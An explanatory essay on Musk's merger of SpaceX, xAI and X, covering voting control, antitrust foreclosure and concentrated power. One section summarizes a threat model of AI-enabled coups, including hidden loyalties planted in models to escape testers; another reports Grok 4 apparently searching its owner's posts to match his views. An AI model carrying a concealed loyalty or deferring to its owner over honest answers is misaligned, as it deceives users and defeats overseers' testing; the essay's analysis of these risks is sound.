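# The debate over Elon Musk's control of a frontier AI developer, a social network and a satellite company

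## What was combined, and how much control Musk has

Elon Musk is the chief executive, chairman and controlling shareholder of SpaceX, a company that launches rockets, sells internet access from its own satellites, owns the social network X and trains the Grok family of AI models. At the start of 2025, the rocket company, the social network and the AI developer were separate businesses under Musk. After two mergers and a stock-market listing, they are one public company. SpaceX is now a frontier AI developer, meaning it trains general-purpose AI models that match or come close to the most capable ones.

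### How the companies came together

Musk founded the AI developer, xAI, in March 2023 with 11 researchers. It began as a Nevada public-benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. It had dropped that status by May 2024. Musk had bought Twitter, since renamed X, in October 2022. On 28 March 2025 xAI bought X in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion ($45 billion less $12 billion of debt).

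SpaceX then bought xAI on 2 February 2026, again in stock. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, so xAI's owners received a fifth of the merged company. Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller in both deals, so the accounts in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, treat the three companies as if they had always been one. His control is also a reason to treat the merger prices with some caution, because xAI had outside investors but nobody independent of Musk ran either side of the negotiations.

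SpaceX's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 12 June 2026. The offer price of $135 a share valued the company at about $1.77 trillion. The offering raised $85.7 billion, according to The Standard's *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026), and the company's market value soon passed $2 trillion. By early August the stock had fallen by roughly half from its peak, though it recovered part of that loss during the month.

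Four days after the listing, SpaceX exercised an option to buy Anysphere, the maker of the AI coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion in newly issued shares. The deal closed on 14 August. SpaceX has also told investors that it is evaluating a combination with Tesla, Musk's electric-car company.

The AI business, xAI, changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026. In October, after President Trump told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", Musk renamed the business SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI.

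### What each business supplies

SpaceXSI makes Grok and runs the data centers behind it: Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, and Colossus II, which straddles Memphis and Southaven, Mississippi. Their computing capacity reached 1.4 gigawatts by the middle of 2026, up from 0.4 a year earlier, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. (Data centers are usually measured by the electricity they draw.)

SpaceXSI rents much of this capacity to its competitors. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pays $1.25 billion a month under a contract described in Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and in June Google agreed to pay $920 million a month once its contract reaches the full rate. Either side of the debate can cite these contracts, because they make SpaceXSI a supplier to companies it is trying to beat but also show it selling a scarce input to rivals instead of withholding it. Both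 contracts have 90-day termination clauses, so the arrangement could end quickly.

X gives Grok a constant supply of new posts to draw on and a way to reach users. SpaceX calls the network a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI products. It estimated that X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly users in March 2026, of whom about 117 million, or roughly one in five, used Grok's AI features. That is a large audience for a model first released in late 2023, but owning the network had not turned most of its users into Grok users.

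The rocket business has launched more than 80% of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023, by SpaceX's count, and the company describes itself as the US government's primary launch provider. Its satellites provide Starlink, an internet service, and Starshield, a secure version for military and government users. Fortune (2026) reported that Starlink's subscribers had doubled in a year to 12 million by mid-2026. Cursor, the newest addition, brings a product for writing software and the customers who use it.

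X and Grok are already linked in daily use, but the link between rockets and AI is still mostly a plan. SpaceX gave orbital data centers, which are solar-powered satellites carrying AI computers, as a main reason for buying xAI, and it expects to begin launching them "as early as 2028".

The other link in practice has been financial. In 2025 the Starlink segment earned an operating profit of $4.4 billion on revenue of $11.4 billion. The AI segment, which includes X, lost $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion and accounted for $12.7 billion of the group's $20.7 billion in capital spending. Its share rose to about three quarters in the first quarter of 2026. An independent xAI would have had to raise that money from lenders and investors.

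That picture of a profitable satellite business supporting an unprofitable AI business is already somewhat out of date. AI revenue was $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, including $1.6 billion from cloud contracts. Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter and passed Starlink's. Computing leases, Cursor and Grok all contributed. The group as a whole made an operating profit that quarter.

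### The rights attached to the shares

SpaceX has two classes of common stock. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten, and Musk owns nearly all of them. A Class B share becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an outsider.

The two classes vote together on most questions. The election of directors is the exception, and it matters more than the ten-to-one ratio. According to SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), the charter lets Class B holders elect a majority of the directors for as long as any Class B shares exist. Whoever owns most of the Class B stock can therefore appoint and dismiss most of the board, regardless of the overall vote. Musk also chooses the remaining directors for as long as he has more than half of all votes.

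Only a vote of the Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, as chairman or from the board, according to a Fortune (2026) article on a protest letter from pension funds. He holds more than nine tenths of those shares, so he cannot be removed unless he votes for it.

Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have a majority of independent directors and to leave executive pay and director nominations to them. It exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. SpaceX has said that it will rely on the exemption. Its audit committee, which oversees the accounts, must still consist entirely of independent directors, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026).

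Shareholders who can't outvote a controller can sometimes sue, but SpaceX restricts this too. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ, citing excerpts of the listing documents, reported that the company's terms send certain shareholder claims to arbitration and limit where shareholders can bring them. In arbitration, a private arbitrator decides the case, normally behind closed doors and without a jury.

SpaceX is also a Texas corporation, which affects derivative suits. A shareholder brings these suits on the company's behalf, typically against directors, who are unlikely to sue themselves. Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, sets no minimum holding for such a suit. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies reserve derivative suits for shareholders who own at least a set fraction of the stock, up to 3%. At SpaceX, a 3% threshold comes to about 407 million shares, or $55 billion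 at the offer price, which very few investors could hold in one company.

Supervoting shares are common among technology companies with a powerful founder. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta with about 13% of the stock. Musk has a much larger majority of the votes at SpaceX, but he also owns a much larger share of the company, and he loses more than anyone else if its value falls.

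### The voting arithmetic

Published figures for Musk's voting power range from about 82% to 85%, and the simplest way to determine which is right is to count the votes.

In a simplified case where Musk held 45% of all shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else's shares had one vote each, he would have 4.5 / (4.5 + 0.55), or 89%, of the votes.

Share counts show that the true number is a little lower. The latest total, for 15 October 2026, comes from SpaceX's third-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026). Musk's holding comes from the June prospectus. His ownership filing in August gave matching figures for 30 June, and he agreed not to sell for 366 days after the listing, so it is reasonable to assume that his holding has not shrunk.

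| | Class A (millions) | Class B (millions) | Share of all stock | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 849 | 5,219 | 44.7% | 86.1% |
| Everyone else | 7,397 | 115 | 55.3% | 13.9% |
| Total | 8,247 | 5,335 | 100% | 100% |

Musk has 849 million votes from Class A shares and 52.19 billion from Class B shares. Together they give him 53.04 billion of the 61.59 billion total votes, or 86.1%, which is slightly above the usual published range.

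The gap between 89% and 86% has two causes. About a seventh of Musk's shares are Class A stock with one vote each, which lowers the figure to 87.6%. Other people hold about 115 million Class B shares with ten votes each, and counting all those votes lowers it by another point and a half.

The older figures were mostly right for their dates. The 85.1% that investingLive (2026) and others took from the May filing described SpaceX before it sold any stock to the public. The 82.4% in the amended filing of 3 June allowed for the new shares but used a count from 31 March, when people other than Musk still had about 477 million Class B shares. Most of those shares have since disappeared, presumably because early investors and employees converted them in order to sell. Each time another insider sells a Class B share, nine votes disappear and Musk's percentage rises without him buying anything. His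 share of the votes has grown since the listing, even as SpaceX issued hundreds of millions of new Class A shares.

Musk has not yet earned 1.3 billion of his Class B shares, but he can already vote them, and they carry 21% of SpaceX's total votes. One billion of them vest only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. The other 302 million depend on market values and on data centers beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year.

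He also holds options on about 350 million more Class B shares, according to WDEZ's report on the August filing. Some articles count these options and so put his stake at 48.4%. If he exercised them all, his share of the votes would rise to nearly 87%.

Ordinary business is unlikely to weaken Musk's control soon. The Motley Fool's *A New SEC Filing Reveals Exactly How Many Shares of SpaceX* (2026) estimates that the Cursor purchase reduced his voting power by less than one percentage point. SpaceX would have to issue about 44 billion new Class A shares, more than three times all its existing stock, to reduce his share of the votes to half. Musk could also sell much of his stock without losing control. If he sold all of the roughly 3.9 billion Class B shares in his trusts and kept only the unearned shares and his Class A stock, he would own 16% of SpaceX and still have about 53% of the votes.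 He would also still elect most of the board, because he would own more than 90% of the remaining Class B shares.

Critics of the combination mainly object that a single group with so much data, computing power, launch capacity and access to users can shut out competitors. They also object that one person whom nobody can remove directs all of it and has the political influence that comes with it. Defenders mainly argue that the combination lets a late entrant compete with OpenAI and Google.

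## The competition argument, and the efficiency reply

The antitrust objection to SpaceX's purchase of xAI is mostly about the future, because nobody yet sells AI computing from orbit on a commercial scale. Critics fear that computing will move to space and that SpaceX, which launches most of what goes there, will be able to hold back xAI's competitors.

### From launch to AI

*Don't let Elon Musk monopolize space compute*, an essay in Matthew Yglesias's newsletter Slow Boring, made this case about a week after the merger. A satellite in the right orbit gets sunlight around the clock, and solar panels are now cheap. Data-center builders have been using up the easiest sites on Earth, so permits and local opposition will probably slow them more in 2028 than in 2026, and more still in 2030. If launches also get cheaper, orbit will at some point become the better place for computers that use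 a lot of energy. SpaceX could then give Grok's computers cheap and early launches while making OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pay more or wait. Economists call it foreclosure when a company helps its own business by denying rivals an input or a route to customers, or by offering it on worse terms.

The essay discounts Musk's timetable and accepts that the launch market could one day support three or four strong competitors. But SpaceX's lead may grow before it shrinks, because of Starship, the much larger rocket it is developing. Slow Boring therefore wanted the government to block the merger or, failing that, impose common-carrier rules.

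The essay goes too far in claiming that the only business reason to merge the companies was anticompetitive, because xAI also badly needed money. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a company with billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other businesses. The Next Web's *SpaceX and xAI*, which is scathing about the deal, calls it a bailout. A bailout may be unfair to SpaceX's other investors, but it is a reason to merge that doesn't depend on excluding competitors.

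Satellite internet offers a partial precedent. Starlink's main rivals, OneWeb and Amazon Leo, already rely on SpaceX's rockets, and Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, warned that AI companies could end up in the same position. The precedent also helps the defence, since SpaceX agreed to launch satellites that compete with Starlink. It doesn't show whether those customers got prices and launch dates as good as Starlink's.

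### When it pays to turn a rival away

SpaceX's purchase of xAI was a vertical merger, meaning the two firms worked at different stages of supply. Authorities usually worry less about these than about mergers between direct competitors. After Musk floated a merger with Tesla in October, a former Justice Department official explained the standard view in *SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny* (Gold, 2026). Regulators see vertical mergers as good for competition because they can make supply chains more efficient, the official said, but may try to block one that leads to foreclosure. *美媒：SpaceX与特斯拉的合并或面临反垄断审查* (2026), from the Chinese news service Sina Finance, summarized the official's example that if only Tesla's cars could use Starlink, other makers of electric or self-driving cars might suffer.

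An authority that suspects foreclosure asks whether the merged company could hurt its rivals by withholding something, and whether it would profit from it.

How much SpaceX could harm a rival by refusing to launch its satellites depends on whether the rival can book another rocket at a similar price. SpaceX launches more than 80% of the mass that reaches orbit, but that figure somewhat overstates its hold over other companies, because much of the mass is its own Starlink satellites. Still, a rival that wanted to launch thousands of heavy satellites would have few other places to go.

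The incentive comes from a trade-off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that SpaceX earns a margin of 40 when it launches a satellite for a rival AI developer, and that the satellite would let the rival serve one more customer. If SpaceX refuses, it loses the 40, and the customer may go to SpaceXSI, where the business is worth 120, or to another developer. Economists call the fraction of such customers who go to SpaceXSI the diversion ratio.

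| Diversion ratio | Gain in AI business | Launch margin lost | Net result of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| 33% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 50% | 60 | 40 | +20 |

Refusing is therefore profitable only if more than a third of the affected customers would choose Grok. That threshold rises if customers can use other rockets. If half of the satellites SpaceX turned away reached orbit with another launch company, the gain at 50% diversion would fall from 60 to 30 and refusal would lose money again. Instead of refusing, SpaceX could raise the price or give its own satellites the earlier launch dates, which would sacrifice less revenue and be harder for a regulator to prove.

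The same test works for X. Its posts are useful to AI developers, especially for recent news, and SpaceX could stop licensing them to rivals and lose little by doing so. According to figures in *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026), data licensing contributed only $88 million of the AI segment's revenue growth of roughly $580 million in 2025, while subscriptions to X and Grok contributed $365 million. But rivals can train on the rest of the web and license news from publishers, so losing X probably wouldn't hurt them much.

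X similarly puts Grok in an app that hundreds of millions of people already use, which no start-up could easily match. Yet most of those people don't use Grok, and other developers reach the public through their own apps. X seems to give Grok a real advantage, but competitors don't seem to need X to reach users.

### What changed when the companies merged

Musk already ran both companies, so merging them may not have changed anything. He had moved resources between his businesses before. In December 2023 he had Nvidia send X 12,000 AI chips meant for Tesla, and Tesla took X's later orders in exchange.

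In the invented example, the merger slightly reduced Musk's own incentive to foreclose. Mogin Law's *“Jane! Stop this Crazy Thing!” Artificial Intelligence Antitrust Questions Get Extraterrestrial* put his stake in SpaceX before the merger at 42% and described him as xAI's majority owner. If he owned exactly half of xAI, refusing a launch would have cost him 16.8 (42% of 40) through SpaceX. He would have gained 15 through xAI at 25% diversion and 30 at 50%, which put his personal threshold at a diversion ratio of 28%. It is now 33%, the same as the company's, because he owns the same fraction of both businesses.

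The merger changed everyone else's incentives more than Musk's. Before it, SpaceX's other shareholders would have borne 58% of the lost launch margin, and those who held no xAI stock would have received nothing in return. SpaceX's directors would have had to explain why they turned away a paying customer to help another of Musk's companies. Now the same shareholders bear the loss and receive the gain, so SpaceX's investors have much less reason to object.

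That change also makes the main efficiency possible. When two separate companies do business, each normally adds a margin, and the final customer pays both. A merged company can launch its own satellites at cost and charge less for the AI service. SpaceX could hardly have offered xAI launches at cost while the two had different owners, for the same reason it could hardly have turned away xAI's rivals.

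Shared capital has probably mattered most so far. Musk's companies could already move money between them, as when Tesla invested $2 billion in xAI, but each transfer needed a deal. After the merger, SpaceX could spend Starlink's earnings on AI without such a deal. The spending was heavy even for SpaceX, whose cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

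The handling of rivals' information is harder to assess. A launch customer has to tell the launch company what its satellite weighs, when it will be ready and something about how it works. While xAI was a separate company, a contract could forbid SpaceX to pass those details on, although Musk could already see information at both companies. Now that the two are one company, a rival has to trust internal barriers that it cannot inspect. The two businesses also share senior people. Michael Nicolls, a senior vice president at Starlink, became xAI's president in April 2026.

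Common control also affects merger filings. American law requires companies to notify the authorities of large mergers in advance, but it generally exempts deals where one person already holds at least half the votes on both sides. Musk's reported stakes suggest that the xAI deal may have qualified for this exemption, which removes the notice and the waiting period, but the authorities can still sue afterwards. A merger with Tesla would be different, because Musk runs Tesla without a majority of its votes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Musk was asked why Tesla and SpaceX are still separate companies*, judged that such a merger would very likely need European Union clearance before closing.

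### The case for integration

SpaceX argues that the merger combines the skills needed to put AI computing in orbit. In its *S-1* (2026), the first public filing for the listing, the company said that reusable rockets, large-scale satellite manufacturing and operating experience would let it deploy AI satellites quickly and cheaply.

Musk's merger memo argued for putting data centers in orbit because Earth could not meet AI's demand for electricity "without imposing hardship on communities and the environment" (Mogensen, *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI*). It also estimated that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years (Forrester, 2026, *Musk merges SpaceX with xAI*). Musk soon narrowed this to 36 months and "probably closer to 30" in a podcast quoted by Siegler in *Sometimes It's Too Slow*, which would be between the middle of 2028 and early 2029. SpaceX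 expects its first orbital data centers in 2028 at the earliest, so they would have to be cheaper than computing on Earth almost immediately.

The best engineering case comes from *The SpaceX IPO and Data Centers in Space*, an article written shortly before the listing by the technology newsletter Stratechery. The article suggests treating each satellite as one rack of computers and linking thousands of them by laser. The largest Starlink satellite then in orbit used about 25 kilowatts, while a top Nvidia rack on Earth uses up to 135. A satellite that handled about 100 kilowatts might do similar work to that rack, because it would need less equipment for cooling and distributing power. It would suit AI agents that work through long tasks unattended, since nobody is waiting for each reply.

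Heat is the main difficulty. A satellite has no air or water to carry heat away and can lose it only by radiation. Stratechery estimates that each rack needs more than 200 square meters of radiator. Tokos cites an estimate of 2.15 million square feet, or about 200,000 square meters, for a single orbital data center. The two figures are compatible, since that area would serve about a thousand racks at Stratechery's figure. Spreading the computers across many satellites makes each radiator manageable but doesn't reduce the total radiator area that SpaceX has to build and launch.

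Cost is a further obstacle. Even Policy Gradients' *A Wardenclyffe in Space*, which argues that orbital data centers deserve a chance, reports projections that they will cost about three times as much as those on Earth unless launch prices fall tenfold. SpaceX has asked the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites, to approve up to a million orbital data centers. At 100 kilowatts each, a million would supply 100 gigawatts, about 70 times the capacity of SpaceX's data centers in mid-2026. The application gave no cost estimate or schedule. Starship has made some progress since then, releasing a Starlink V3 satellite that photographed the rocket just afterward (Boucher 2026, in *SpaceX Q3 2026*).

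Some defenders object that regulators have nothing to protect yet. One reader of the Slow Boring essay replied that no market for orbital computing exists. Another wanted regulators to let Musk prove the concept and step in only once it had harmed customers or competition. The second reader also doubted that other companies had plans SpaceX could obstruct, but several do. Mogin Law, an antitrust firm that called for an investigation in material it labeled attorney advertising, lists Google's Project Suncatcher, which plans a prototype in 2027, and Axiom Space, which is building data-center modules for orbit. A start-up called Starcloud has already run an Nvidia H100 chip in space. None of them operates on a large scale or combines launch, satellites and AI development as SpaceX does.

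The uncertainty of orbital computing is a reasonable argument against blocking the merger, but it also weakens the case for the savings. If orbital data centers fail, SpaceX gains no power over AI from its rockets, and the main efficiency it claimed for the merger disappears. Someone who expects them to succeed by 2029 has to take the foreclosure risk about as seriously as the savings. Stratechery, which supported the listing, wrote that SpaceX could become a "monopoly provider of marginal compute capacity" even without xAI. Blocking the merger would have left SpaceX's lead in launch intact, but SpaceX would have had less reason to use it against AI developers.

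A different defence is that customers gain from another serious competitor, whatever happens in orbit. Grok entered a market in which its competitors already had rich owners or partners. OpenAI has worked closely with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon. Google owns a leading AI developer, its own AI chips, a cloud business and some of the world's most widely used consumer products. If Google may combine these, it is hard to see why a weaker competitor should have to stand alone. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) presented the merger as Musk's attempt to strengthen a company whose results had been mixed.

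### Grok's position and the rivals who rent from SpaceX

xAI's finances support the claim that it needed help. Its $6.4 billion loss in 2025 was about four times the previous year's, while revenue grew by only 22%. It lost another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, on revenue that Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) put at $818 million. A company in that state was in no position to dominate AI. It might have had to shrink or sell itself if SpaceX hadn't bought it.

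There is less evidence that the merger has produced a stronger challenger. Stratechery placed xAI's model fifth shortly before the June listing and noted that the whole founding team had recently left. The AI segment's revenue has since risen sharply, but much of the increase came from renting out computers. At their full rates, the Anthropic and Google contracts together bring in $6.5 billion a quarter, equal to 86% of the segment's third-quarter revenue. Their actual share was probably lower, because they may not have run at full rates for the whole quarter. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports that SpaceX's filing doesn't identify its AI customers' industries, and cites the analyst Craig Moffett's view that SpaceX needs customers outside the technology sector. The revenue figures show that SpaceX has become a large computing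 supplier, but they are much weaker evidence of whether people are choosing Grok over Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini.

Computing power is no longer what limits Grok. The research group Epoch AI treated Colossus II as the world's largest AI data center in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026). Boucher reported that SpaceX plans to spend $35 billion to $40 billion on capital projects in the fourth quarter, about twice what it spent in the third. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also rent out computing capacity on a huge scale, so this spending doesn't give SpaceX control over computing on Earth.

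The Anthropic contract provides real numbers for a rough foreclosure test. Anthropic pays about $15 billion a year for Colossus, and Stratechery guessed that Anthropic would earn $45 billion from that capacity. If SpaceX took the computers back for Grok, it would have to win about a third of that $45 billion just to replace the rent, and more to cover the cost of serving those customers. (The threshold is the same as in the invented example by coincidence.) A developer in fifth place would be unlikely to manage that, because most of the customers would presumably go to OpenAI or Google, or stay with Anthropic while it found computers elsewhere. Under the theory, a company with a weak AI product would rent to its rivals, as SpaceX has done.

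This is a problem for the challenger defence. If the merger helps Grok catch up, as its defenders hope, more of Anthropic's customers will see Grok as a good substitute and the diversion ratio will rise. It could then become profitable for SpaceX to cut Anthropic off, which it could do on 90 days' notice. SpaceX's current willingness to supply rivals is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if Grok caught up.

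The clearest attempt so far to withhold an input was made by a competitor against one of Musk's companies. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to the coding tool on 12 November. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk's takeover, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. That admission concerned distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed hands. It kept its existing models available during the notice period but declined to supply new ones, including the forthcoming Astra.

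OpenAI's planned cutoff of Cursor never took effect. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI extended the November deadline and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. SpaceX had just renamed Cursor as Grok Build, and the tool now offers OpenAI's full GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement also strengthens the protections on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs.

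OpenAI sells its own coding tool, so it may have had competitive motives besides the ones it gave. Either way, the dispute shows that SpaceX depends on its rivals too. If SpaceX removed their models from Grok Build to favor Grok, many programmers could switch to another tool, and OpenAI could withhold its next model. Two large companies that need each other can settle such conflicts by contract, but a start-up that needed SpaceX to launch its first orbital data center would have far less to bargain with.

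## The case against one person's control, and the replies

Someone could accept everything defenders say about competition and still object to Musk's power over other people, many of whom are neither customers nor shareholders of his companies. Even if SpaceX launched its rivals' satellites at fair prices and competition from Grok made every other chatbot cheaper, one person would still direct an AI developer, a social network and a satellite system that armies rely on.

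### How AI could make cooperation unnecessary

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organization Forethought, gives the fullest general version of this argument. Even dictators need soldiers to obey them, officials to carry out their policies and workers to keep the economy running, and any of these people can refuse. Forethought argues that AI able to outperform top human experts could do those jobs instead, so a leader would no longer have to win people over.

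The head of an AI developer currently depends on other people too. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Staff could also use the same threat to force a chief executive out. If AI systems did the research, employees would lose that leverage.

Forethought describes three ways this could go wrong. A leader could openly replace staff or soldiers with AI systems that obey the leader above anyone else. An executive could order AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors. If a government then bought those models for its armed forces, its testers might miss the loyalty, especially if their own AI tools were weaker. Finally, a few people could keep the best models to themselves. Developers already use new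 models internally for months before releasing them, and in April 2025 they had no duty to disclose what those models could do.

A coup could also come from outside the armed forces. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups...* (Wiblin, 2025) describes threats that include a private group building its own AI-controlled force and an elected leader using AI to dismantle checks and balances. Power could also concentrate gradually, without anyone seizing it, if AI made wealth much more unequal and made it harder for people to understand what was happening.

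Forethought's summary names no company or executive, so applying its argument to Musk is an inference. Some of it fits him well. Nobody can dismiss him from SpaceX, which already supplies armed forces, and xAI kept working after its whole founding team left. The part about exclusive access fits badly, at least for now. By Forethought's count, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had led a difficult science benchmark by April 2025. xAI's model was still in about fifth place a year later, and someone trying to monopolize the strongest AI would be unlikely to rent computers to Anthropic. The argument also assumes AI far more capable than the models of early 2025, though models have improved a great deal since.

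The objection to Musk controlling advanced AI is much older than xAI. In September 2017, during talks about turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded it with Musk in 2015, emailed Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control" of artificial general intelligence. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create an AI dictatorship. Sutskever shared that fear and thought it was a reason not to give Musk the same opportunity. Sutskever was negotiating against Musk at the time, and the email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

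More recent critics who name Musk tend to focus on his satellites. Meyerson (2026), in *SpaceX Is a De Facto Government Agency. It Should Be Nationalized*, compared SpaceX with Winchester and Boeing, which made rifles and bombers but had no say in where the military used them. Much of the difference is that a satellite link works only while the supplier keeps providing it, whereas a rifle leaves its maker's control. An AI model that runs on its developer's computers also works only while the developer keeps providing it, and the developer can change its answers overnight.

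### Grok in July 2025

Musk complained in June 2025 that Grok was too liberal. When it told a user that right-wing political violence had been more common than left-wing violence since 2016, he called this a "major fail", accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it. On 4 July he announced that Grok had improved significantly. Two days later, xAI added two instructions to the text that guides the chatbot's replies, telling it to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

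On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and withdrew the instruction about political incorrectness. Four days later xAI apologised and blamed a separate update, active for 16 hours, that had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users. That update also included an instruction not to be afraid of offending politically correct people.

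Nobody has shown that Musk wanted this output, and xAI had clearly lost control of its chatbot. The episode is better evidence of haste than of Musk successfully imposing his views. xAI pushed Grok in the direction he had asked for, and nobody caught the results before they appeared publicly on a network he also owned.

A smaller incident that week is stronger evidence of his control. On 10 July, Grok's answer to a question about the biggest threat to Western civilization was misinformation and disinformation. Musk apologized for the "idiotic" response and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day the answer was low birth rates, one of his regular themes. His ability to change Grok's answers had limits, though. The New York Times tested versions of Grok on 41 political questions and found that by 11 July the updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half and to the left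 on about a third.

Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering a contentious question. xAI said that the model, when asked for its opinion, had reasoned that it should match its company or its owner. The company then changed the model's instructions. If xAI's explanation is right, a model can start deferring to its owner without anyone ordering it to, though Grok's behaviour was far from that of the loyal AI workforce Forethought describes.

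### Ukraine's satellite links

In September 2022 Musk ordered SpaceX engineers to cut Starlink coverage near Kherson during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, according to three people who spoke to Reuters. Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* attributed the order to his fear of nuclear escalation. According to Brovko's *Reuters: Elon Musk ordered Starlink to be turned off*, the engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals, which disrupted drones, artillery and a plan to encircle Russian troops. SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate. If the sources are right, a private citizen changed the course of a battle based on his own judgment of nuclear risk. His fear may have been reasonable, but such a decision normally belongs to a government.

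It is less clear who made the decision in October 2026, when Ukrainian drones using Starshield began losing their connection at high speed, which disrupted air defenses. For ten days, Ukraine's army could not find out who was responsible. Officials first told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House (The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, 2026). Other sources then told The Wall Street Journal that Musk had given it, but they disagreed about whether he had spoken to Trump beforehand (Meduza, *Did Trump know Musk was about to restrict Ukraine’s military Starlink service?*, 2026). Musk said that Washington controlled Starshield. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that nobody in the government had asked for any change (Cook, *Zelensky adviser slams Musk over claims Ukraine violated Starlink terms*, 2026). On 24 October, the day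 full service returned, Musk said that SpaceX had closed a "loophole" because Ukraine had broken the terms of the civilian Starlink service by using it for offensive strikes. An adviser to President Zelensky replied that such strikes were impossible because civilian terminals on drones were already limited to 70–90 km/h and didn't work over Russia (ABC News, *Ukraine disputes Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms of service*, 2026). Musk's explanation also covers only Starlink, while Ukraine's main complaint was about Starshield.

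### Whether anyone inside can overrule Musk

Three large public investors objected to SpaceX's governance in a joint letter on 13 May 2026: CalPERS, which manages pensions for California's public employees, and the comptrollers of New York City and New York State. They called the company's plan "the most management-favorable governance structure ever brought to the U.S. markets" at such a scale, according to *‘Tap dancing through a minefield’* (Occhino, 2026). SpaceX went public a month later with the supervoting shares, the arbitration rule and the limits on shareholder suits in place.

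Tesla is a more informative test, because Musk has only about a fifth of its votes. In November 2025 its shareholders voted on a nonbinding proposal to invest in xAI, with about 1.06 billion shares in favor, 916 million against and 473 million abstaining. Support was 54% excluding abstentions, but Tesla's bylaws count abstentions as votes against, which lowered it to 43%, and the proposal failed. In January Tesla disclosed that it had invested $2 billion in xAI anyway. The board was free to do this because the vote was nonbinding, and it could point to the majority among those who took a side. Even so, Tesla put its shareholders' money into another of Musk's companies soon after they had failed to approve the idea.

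The Race to the Bottom's *SpaceX & xAI* compares SpaceX's purchase of xAI with Tesla's earlier purchase of SolarCity, a struggling solar company in which Musk also held shares. Tesla shareholders sued, alleging that he had pushed the board into a bailout. Musk won, but he had to defend the deal in open court. SpaceX's shareholders would find it much harder to bring a similar case to trial.

The failed merger between Tesla and SpaceX is the main evidence that others can still stop Musk. He said in October 2026 that combining the companies was "a good idea", but he had a conflict of interest and stayed out of the talks, which committees from the two boards conducted. On 7 December the companies announced that they had ended the talks because the committees could not agree on price and other terms. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk’s dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall*,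 took this as a sign that Musk's power over his public companies has limits.

Tesla's shareholders could also have stopped the deal, which needed the support of a majority of all Tesla's shares, not just of those voted. If Musk's fifth counted, he needed another 30% of the total, or three eighths of everyone else's shares. *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives a similar figure of 40%. *Talks Fall Apart to Merge Tesla and SpaceX* (Landymore, 2026) reports that investors and advisers expected Tesla's shareholders to want a premium of around 20%.

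A premium of that size would have cost Musk himself a lot of money. On the last trading day before the announcement, SpaceX was worth about $1.79 trillion and Tesla $1.62 trillion. An all-stock merger at those prices would have given Tesla's shareholders 47.5% of the combined company. A 20% premium would have raised their share to 52%, transferring about $155 billion to them from SpaceX's shareholders. Musk owns about 45% of SpaceX, so he would have lost roughly $70 billion on that stake. If he owns a fifth of Tesla's stock, he would have gained $31 billion on it.

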